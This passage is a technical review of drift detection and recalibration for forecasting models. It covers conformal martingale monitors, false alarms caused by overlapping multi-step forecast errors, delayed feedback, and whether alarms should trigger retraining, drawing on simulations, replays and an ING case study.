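With a lifetime limit, the miss-rate monitor took three to five times as long as WATCH to detect the change. With a fixed average run length, it was about equally fast on two data sets and 35% slower on the third. Both versions used only misses, so losing information about the size of errors is probably not the main reason for the large gap in the first comparison. The confidence bounds in the lifetime test may matter more. However, the faster version required far more computing time, because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of observations.

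Weighting cost almost nothing here. The average delays of WATCH and an ordinary conformal test martingale differed by about 2% at most.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, compared a signal based on misses with a drift score that needs no outcomes. The drift score is computed from the frequencies in the recent data, which show, for example, how strong the daily cycle is. The signal based on misses is the coverage deficit, which is how far coverage over the last 50 forecasts has fallen below 90%. The coverage deficit was better at distinguishing the periods before and after the change in all seven combinations of scenario and planted change, though in two of them the difference was about one standard error or less.

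When the level, variance and frequency of a series changed together, the coverage deficit detected 97% of the changes within 300 steps and the drift score detected 51%. When only the frequency changed, both signals were nearly useless. The drift score was faster in one scenario with a gradual change in frequency, with a median delay of 22 steps compared with 64 for the coverage deficit. But it exceeded its alarm threshold in 6.3% of the steps before the change, compared with 1.1% for the coverage deficit. Both thresholds were set to be exceeded in about 1% of those steps.

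### A model that failed without outward signs

A simulation by Mahmood and colleagues shows that a frozen model can fail badly. A wireless transmitter forecasts an upper limit for interference in the next time slot and reserves enough capacity to handle it. Interference should stay within the limit in 99% of slots. The researchers trained the forecaster on 1,000 slots, then ran it 100 times for 20,000 slots, during which they changed the number and strength of interfering transmitters.

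Without refitting, the model's coverage fell to between 59% and 75% in the four scenarios where interference increased. It fell below 50% during the periods when one scenario tripled the strength of all interference. The model's output still showed no sign of failure, because its limits were plausible and its use of capacity was within 8% of that of a transmitter with perfect knowledge of the next slot.

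A count of misses would have revealed the change. The transmitter knows the interference after each slot, so it could have counted them. When the number of interfering transmitters doubled, the miss rate rose from about 3.5% to 25%. The earlier rate was above 1% because 1,000 training slots were too few for an accurate 99% limit, and a monitor that used 1% as its baseline would probably have raised a false alarm before the change. If misses were independent, an ideal test could detect the rise to 25% in about ten slots. It would take longer in the simulation, where each interfering message lasts ten slots and misses come in clusters.

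Counting misses would have been much less useful when half the interfering transmitters left. Coverage after the change was 99.1%, almost exactly the target, but the frozen model used 43% more capacity than would have been needed with perfect knowledge, compared with 26% more for a model that adapted.

Mahmood and colleagues used a detector that divides interference into 15 levels and checks whether it moves between them as it did in training. It does not monitor observations outside the prediction intervals. The median detection delay was 200 to 370 slots for sudden changes in the number or strength of transmitters. When the transmitters only became busier, the detector missed the change in about a quarter of runs, and the median delay in the other runs was at least 1,500 slots.

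The simulation does not strongly support using a detector over routine updating. Refitting the model every 200 slots on all past data kept coverage between 96% and 99% without a detector. Adding the detector and adjusting the model after each alarm reduced capacity use by a further 6% to 13% in the scenarios that changed the distribution of interference levels.

### Recalibrating after an alarm

An obvious response to an alarm is to discard old errors and recalibrate on recent ones. Opoku and Banahene tested an automatic version of this in a comparison of ten interval methods. This version keeps fewer past errors in the calibration set as their drift score rises. To isolate the effect of dropping old errors, they compared two methods that held the nominal level fixed and differed mainly in this step.

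The comparison covered two forecasters in each of twelve simulated scenarios, with 100 runs per combination. It used the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for observations that fall outside it. Drift-triggered recalibration improved the score in 6 of the 24 combinations, made it worse in 11 and made no clear difference in 7. Its effect on interval width ranged from a 0.9% decrease to a 2.5% increase.

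In one scenario, coverage after the main change was 88.3% with recalibration and 87.2% without it. In the two stable phases, coverage was slightly lower with recalibration. Opoku and Banahene suggest that discarding old errors helps after a lasting change but hurts when earlier conditions return, though they did not test this explanation. The drift score was a poor detector in several scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about recalibration after a reliable alarm.

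An earlier version of this work reported much larger gains for the full method, with intervals 28% narrower for electricity and 42% narrower for temperature than those of Gibbs and Candès's method. But the new method's intervals were centred on a better forecast. When both methods used the same forecast, the differences were 0.0% for electricity and 0.9% for temperature. This correction makes the later results more credible.

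The wireless simulation also showed that discarding data lowered coverage. After the number of transmitters doubled, coverage was 97.5% for a model that discarded the data from before the estimated start of the change, and 98.6% for one that kept and reorganised up to 1,000 past observations for each interference level. With the second approach, false alarms also had little effect. The detector raised about five in each stable run of 20,000 slots, but they increased the use of capacity by less than 0.5%. An operator whose response to an alarm uses this little extra capacity can choose a sensitive detector.

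### Differences between planted and real changes

Every trial in the PITMonitor benchmark contained a change. Real changes may be much rarer, which affects how far an operator should trust an alarm, and experiments with planted changes cannot show how common real ones are. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each run for 5,000 observations, and only 20 of them undergo a sudden change like the one in the benchmark. With a detection rate of 96%, PITMonitor would raise about 19 true alarms. Even if the false alarm rate for the other 980 stayed at 3.8%, it would also raise about 37 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

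Researchers also choose the size, speed and duration of a planted change. Most of the changes above were large and lasted until the end of the run, which favours monitors that accumulate evidence. *When Your Model Stops Working* warns that PITMonitor may detect a brief change late or miss it. Outcomes in these simulations also arrived immediately, whereas an operator may have to wait days or weeks for them. Mahmood and colleagues have not yet tested their method on measured interference.

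A ranking of signals based on simulations may not hold for real data either. Opoku and Banahene applied both signals to daily movements of the S&P 500. In January 2022, the coverage of their adaptive 90% intervals fell to 75%. The drift score for that month was the seventh highest of 91 months, while the coverage deficit ranked only 26th, probably because it looks back over 50 trading days. In March, when coverage had recovered to 91%, the coverage deficit was among the nine highest and the drift score ranked 83rd. The coverage deficit, which had done better with planted changes, was therefore slower in this episode. However, because the date of the change is unknown, its high value in March could have been either a late alarm about January or a correct one about a market that was still different.

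## Replays of recorded series through forecasting models

Opoku and Banahene's test on the S&P 500 was a replay, in which researchers feed a recorded series to a model one observation at a time, as if it were arriving live. A replay contains the seasonal patterns, persistent errors and unusual events that simulations usually leave out. But nobody knows for certain whether or when the process changed, so it is hard to tell false alarms from correct ones.

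Researchers can get around this by planting a change in the recorded data. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) did this with retail sales, for example by cutting holiday demand by 40% or making the swings in demand three times as large. Researchers can also replay the unaltered series and compare the number of alarms with the monitor's guarantee. If at most 5% of runs should ever raise a false alarm but nearly all of them raise an alarm, either most of the series changed or the guarantee does not hold.

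### A monitor that always raised an alarm

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, replayed five public series through frozen versions of TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, three general-purpose forecasting models pretrained on many different series. Two of the five series are oil temperatures in electricity transformers, and the others cover weather, electricity use and road traffic. The values are 10 minutes, 15 minutes or an hour apart, and the test periods last from nine months to just over two years. At each step, the model used the latest 96 values to forecast the next 96, or four days of hourly data.

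An online corrector then adjusted every forecast by multiplying each of its 96 values by one number and adding another. It updated both numbers as outcomes arrived. To monitor the corrector, the researchers squared each of a forecast's 96 errors, divided each square by the variance that the corrector expected at that horizon, and summed the results into one score. A conformal test martingale ranked this score among the previous 250 and bet on small p-values, with an alarm threshold of 20. This monitor used only the size of the errors, so it did not count interval misses.

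Three variants of the system used the monitor, and each ran 45 times on the unaltered series. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm, although a 5% limit would allow about seven. The first alarm typically came after 460 steps, and the runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. With the threshold raised from 20 to 100,000,000, at least 87 of 90 replays still raised an alarm. A textbook version of the monitor, which ranks each score among all earlier ones, raised an alarm in all 180 of its replays.

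CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts did no better. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, an earlier paper on the same replays, reports a median of 320 alarms per run for Shiryaev–Roberts at a threshold of 10,000, where one to five were expected.

The 135 runs are less evidence than they seem, because they all come from five series and many differ only in their random numbers. Some of the alarms may also have been correct. The researchers call these runs "clean" because nobody tampered with the data, but the process that produced the data may still have changed. Still, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on independent artificial scores, so the software was not at fault, and the problem was probably the scores from the replays.

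### Ninety-five shared outcomes

A forecast issued at noon for the next 96 hours and one issued at 1 p.m. have 95 hours in common. Suppose the error for a given hour is the same in both forecasts, and call its scaled square ξ. The score of the forecast issued at hour i is then

sᵢ = ξᵢ₊₁ + ξᵢ₊₂ + … + ξᵢ₊₉₆.

If the ξ are independent and each has variance v, the score has variance 96v. Two forecasts issued k hours apart share 96 − k terms, so their scores have covariance (96 − k)v and correlation (96 − k)/96. The correlations in the replays were lower, but they also fell to about zero near 96 steps.

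| Steps between forecasts | Shared outcomes | Correlation by the formula | Average correlation in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 72 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |

Overlapping scores are not exchangeable, because neighbours are almost perfectly correlated while scores 96 steps apart are independent. If the scores were exchangeable, their order would not matter and every pair would have the same correlation. The limit on false alarms therefore fails even if the model is perfect and the data's distribution does not change.

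With the bets in this monitor, five p-values of 0.05 in a row raise wealth from 1 to about 36. Independent scores would produce five p-values that low about once in 3.2 million attempts, but one hour with a very large error can keep overlapping scores high for 96 steps, so the monitor in effect counts the same error up to 96 times.

Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation of 60 runs, each 20,000 steps long. The errors were random noise whose distribution never changed, and the monitor used the true variance. Each forecast had 96 fresh errors in one version, while consecutive forecasts in the other shared 95 of their 96 errors, as they would in a real series. The textbook monitor raised a false alarm in two or three runs with fresh errors and in 58 or 59 runs with shared ones. The counts vary because the p-values include a random element. The results were almost the same for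 horizons of 24 and 192 steps.

Overlap explains only part of the alarms in the recorded series. When the researchers scored one randomly chosen step of each forecast, so that neighbouring scores rarely shared an outcome, 181 of 270 replays still raised an alarm. All 45 runs without a corrector also raised alarms, because the frozen models' errors persist over time.

A corrector that is still converging can also cause false alarms. In another simulation without any change, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs with a warm-up of 500 steps, because the corrector's noise estimate had not yet converged. With a warm-up of 2,000 steps, it raised none. An unconverged noise estimate does not explain the alarms on the recorded series, where the monitor still raised an alarm in every run after the researchers fixed the estimate.

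### From error scores to interval misses

A 96-step forecast can have one prediction region for the whole path or a separate interval for each step. To build a region, *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) scales the error at each horizon by recent errors at that horizon, then combines the scaled errors into one score. The observed path falls outside the region when this score exceeds a threshold, so misses from overlapping forecasts depend on some of the same observations.

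Correlation between neighbouring scores can greatly increase a miss-rate monitor's false alarms. If the scores are roughly normal and neighbours have a correlation of 0.99, a second miss of a 90% region follows the first about 90% of the time, instead of 10%. The earlier bet on misses raises an alarm if it starts with three misses in a row. That would happen to about 8% of monitors, instead of 0.1%, so the false alarm rate would exceed the bet's 5% lifetime limit after only three forecasts.

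Separate intervals have a milder version of the problem. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for such intervals, notes that the errors of optimal h-step-ahead forecasts behave roughly like a moving average process, with correlation lasting h − 1 steps. Misses at long horizons therefore tend to cluster, so a clustering test could reject a sound interval.

Intervals for the next step do not overlap, so an operator could monitor only those. In the replays, using only errors one step ahead reduced the number of runs with an alarm from all 45 to 27, all from three of the five series. However, this monitor might not detect a change that affects only the later steps of a forecast.

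### Using every 96th forecast

Forecasts issued 96 steps apart share no outcomes. If the errors are independent and the monitor uses their true variance, the scores of every 96th forecast are also independent, and Han and colleagues proved that the 5% limit holds again for such scores. In the simulation with shared errors, fewer than 1% of the streams containing only every 96th score raised an alarm, compared with 74% of equally long streams of consecutive scores.

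Thinning also reduced alarms in the recorded series, but it did not restore the guarantee. With immediate feedback, the share of streams with an alarm was 3% after thinning, compared with 63% for the same number of consecutive scores. In the weather series, 13% of thinned streams still had an alarm. For the frozen models' own errors, 26 of 45 thinned streams had an alarm, which suggests that these errors persist for much longer than 96 steps.

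Thinning makes detection much slower. The earlier bet needs 20 forecasts to detect a 30% miss rate. With hourly data, that takes less than a day if the monitor uses every forecast, but 80 days if it uses every 96th.

A large change takes less time to detect. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and ran a detector that used every 96th score. It raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with the change and in 8 of 45 runs without it. The median delay was 405 steps when outcomes were available immediately and 501 when they arrived 96 steps later. For hourly data, these delays are about 17 and 21 days.

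An operator could also run 96 thinned monitors, each starting one step after the last, so that every forecast is used. To keep the overall limit at 5%, each monitor would need a threshold of 1,920 instead of 20, which requires about 2.5 times as much evidence. The monitors would often raise alarms together because they use nearly the same outcomes. Running all 96 therefore probably recovers little of the lost speed.

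### Waiting for the outcomes

The second delay includes an extra 96 steps because a forecast's last outcome takes that long to arrive. This wait is separate from late reporting of cases or sales and occurs even if every measurement is available immediately. It lasts as long as the period being forecast, whether that is 96 hours or two weeks.

Monitors can use partial results before a full forecast period ends. The first outcome of a 96-step forecast arrives after one step, and each new outcome provides the actual value for one step of many older forecasts. But *conformalForecast* notes that intervals at longer horizons need more history and take longer to reach the right coverage. A forecast's errors also cannot show a change that appears only in its 96th step until that step has passed.

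Many replays give the model all 96 outcomes immediately after each forecast, without waiting for them to occur. Han and colleagues compared this with two realistic kinds of feedback. The table compares the corrector's mean squared error with the frozen model's in the 15 combinations of model and series.

| Feedback to the corrector | Combinations in which the corrector was better | Median change in error |
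|---|---|---|
| All 96 outcomes at once, impossible in live use | 12 of 15 | 25% lower |
| Each new outcome as it arrives | 1 of 15 | 34% higher |
| All 96 outcomes after 96 steps | 0 of 15 | 60% higher |

With realistic feedback, the corrector was worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. The impossible feedback makes the corrector look useful because it reveals 95 of the 96 values the corrector must predict next. In a separate calculation, a simple formula that used the outcome next to the target removed 84% to 95% of the frozen model's error on four of the series. Formulas that used only information available at the time removed at most 23%.

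The result does not apply to all correctors. ORCA, a corrector that learns to predict the frozen model's errors, had errors 5% to 29% lower than the frozen model's in all 12 combinations outside the weather series, even with delayed feedback. But a monitor of ORCA's errors also raised an alarm in all 45 unaltered runs, so a corrector can improve forecasts without making the monitor reliable.

### The frozen model as a reference

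The corrector adapted within one forecast horizon to a lasting change inserted into the series. Its errors then looked normal again, so they no longer gave evidence of the change. Self-adjusting intervals have a similar effect. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps.

Within 960 steps of the change, a detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector raised no alarms on the corrector's errors, or on the frozen model's errors in runs without the change. Monitoring the frozen model takes little extra work here because the corrector already needs its forecasts.

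After the change, however, the corrector's errors with realistic feedback were 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on every series except weather. An operator would therefore want the frozen model's forecasts in stable periods and the corrected ones after a lasting change.

One way to get both is to combine the two forecasts, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate. In a follow-up experiment with delayed feedback, this mixture's error in unaltered runs was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's, and at worst 18% above it. After the planted change, the mixture kept most of the corrector's advantage on series other than weather. It needs no alarm, so false alarms cannot harm it, but it can still follow corrupted data. When the researchers temporarily shifted the recorded outcomes, both the mixture and the corrector lost accuracy.

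### When the response does harm

In the main replays, an alarm made the corrector adapt faster for 50 steps. It also quadrupled the uncertainty in the corrector's settings, which made the corrector react more strongly to new errors. During a brief disturbance in the weather series, repeated alarms kept the corrector in this state. With immediate feedback, TimesFM's final error was about 2.6 to 3.1, compared with 0.36 for a corrector without a monitor. With the other two models, the forecasts became so bad that a safety rule stopped the runs.

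With delayed feedback, none of these weather runs had to stop, but their errors were still 1.4 to 2.4 times those of the corrector without a monitor. A response that did not increase the uncertainty avoided most of the damage. An automatic response therefore needs a separate test on unaltered data.

### Should an alarm trigger retraining?

Forecasting models are commonly retrained in response to an alarm, and the usual alternative is to retrain on a fixed schedule. An alarm could help avoid unnecessary retraining when little has changed, or prompt earlier retraining when something has.

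Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, tested this at the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts how much processor capacity and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. ING retrained its models every month. More frequent updates would have taken too much computing time, and staff had to check each new model before using it.

The researchers replayed 16 hourly series from eight machines, recorded between February and November 2023. Their detector compared the latest two weeks of each series with an eight-week reference period, using eight statistics, including variance and autocorrelation. If it raised an alarm, they retrained the model at the end of that week. The bank's restrictions on exporting data ruled out detectors that track a model's performance, so the detector used the series itself rather than forecast errors or interval misses.

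Compared with monthly retraining, retraining after alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts improved for seven series, stayed the same for one and became worse for eight, and errors were 0.8% higher on average. Most of the worsening came from one server, Machine 3, where errors rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. Excluding that server, errors were 0.9% lower on average than with monthly retraining.

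Machine 3 had short, sudden changes. After an alarm, the detector stopped until it had enough data for a new reference period, so it probably missed the changes that followed. The first retraining also came too early to include much data from the new conditions. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest retraining on a fixed schedule for machines like this one and after alarms for the others.

The percentages make the savings look more certain than they are. Monthly retraining meant only about six or seven updates per series, so a 50% saving is about three updates. The models' accuracy was fairly stable for many series even without retraining, which makes any method of skipping updates look good. The study did not compare the alarms with a fixed schedule with equally few updates, so retraining every two months might have worked just as well.

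Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, used forecast errors to decide when to retrain a forecasting model. They trained a small neural network on the past errors of a frozen model to predict whether the average error over the next 48 hours would exceed that of the previous 48. In deployment, the network received errors only from forecasts whose 96 outcomes had all been observed. The system retrained the forecasting model when the predicted rise was unusually large, but at most once every 100 hours.

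They tested this learned trigger on eight public data sets with three forecasting models and compared it with six other policies, including a fixed schedule and the detectors ADWIN and KSWIN applied to the forecast errors. The table shows results averaged over the 24 combinations of data set and model. Its last column shows how many of the retrainings happened while the error of a model that was never retrained was rising.

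| Policy | Retrainings compared with the schedule | Mean squared error compared with the schedule | Retrainings during rising error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | None | 6.7% higher | – |
| Fixed schedule | – | – | 48% |
| ADWIN | 45% fewer | 0.3% higher | 52% |
| KSWIN | 44% more | 1.2% higher | 51% |
| Learned trigger | 14% fewer | 0.1% lower | 71% |

The learned trigger had the best average rank with all three forecasting models, but its advantage over the schedule was usually small. With the TimesNet model, the difference could easily be due to chance. On exchange rates, the trigger retrained the iTransformer model about 21 times, and the error was 20% higher than without any retraining.

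ADWIN's result resembles the one at ING, with about half the retrainings and almost the same accuracy. On most of the data sets, KSWIN retrained nearly as often as the 100-hour limit allowed. Overlapping forecasts are a plausible reason, since they often make recent errors differ from earlier ones even when nothing has changed.

To test whether timing matters, Kwak and colleagues retrained one model, DLinear, at even intervals, as many times as under the learned trigger. The learned trigger was more accurate on seven of eight data sets. But on one set of transformer data, evenly spaced retraining gave an error of 0.562, while the fixed schedule in the main comparison gave 0.451 with almost the same number of retrainings. Such a large gap between two similar schedules is hard to explain, so the test is weak evidence that timing matters.

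Retraining also may not help when the error rises. Kwak and colleagues tested a trigger that used future data to retrain when the error was about to rise, and it was less accurate than the learned trigger on seven of eight data sets. Retraining may fail to help because recent data contain too little of the new conditions, as with Machine 3, or because the old conditions soon return.

Alarms therefore seem more useful for avoiding retraining than for improving accuracy. Avoiding retraining matters at a bank where staff must check every new model, but much less in the benchmark, where one retraining took 0.2 to 3 seconds on the data set for which Kwak and colleagues reported times. When retraining is that fast, a fixed schedule is a reasonable default. Neither study used interval misses to trigger retraining, so it remains unclear whether this would time retraining better than using the size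 of the errors.
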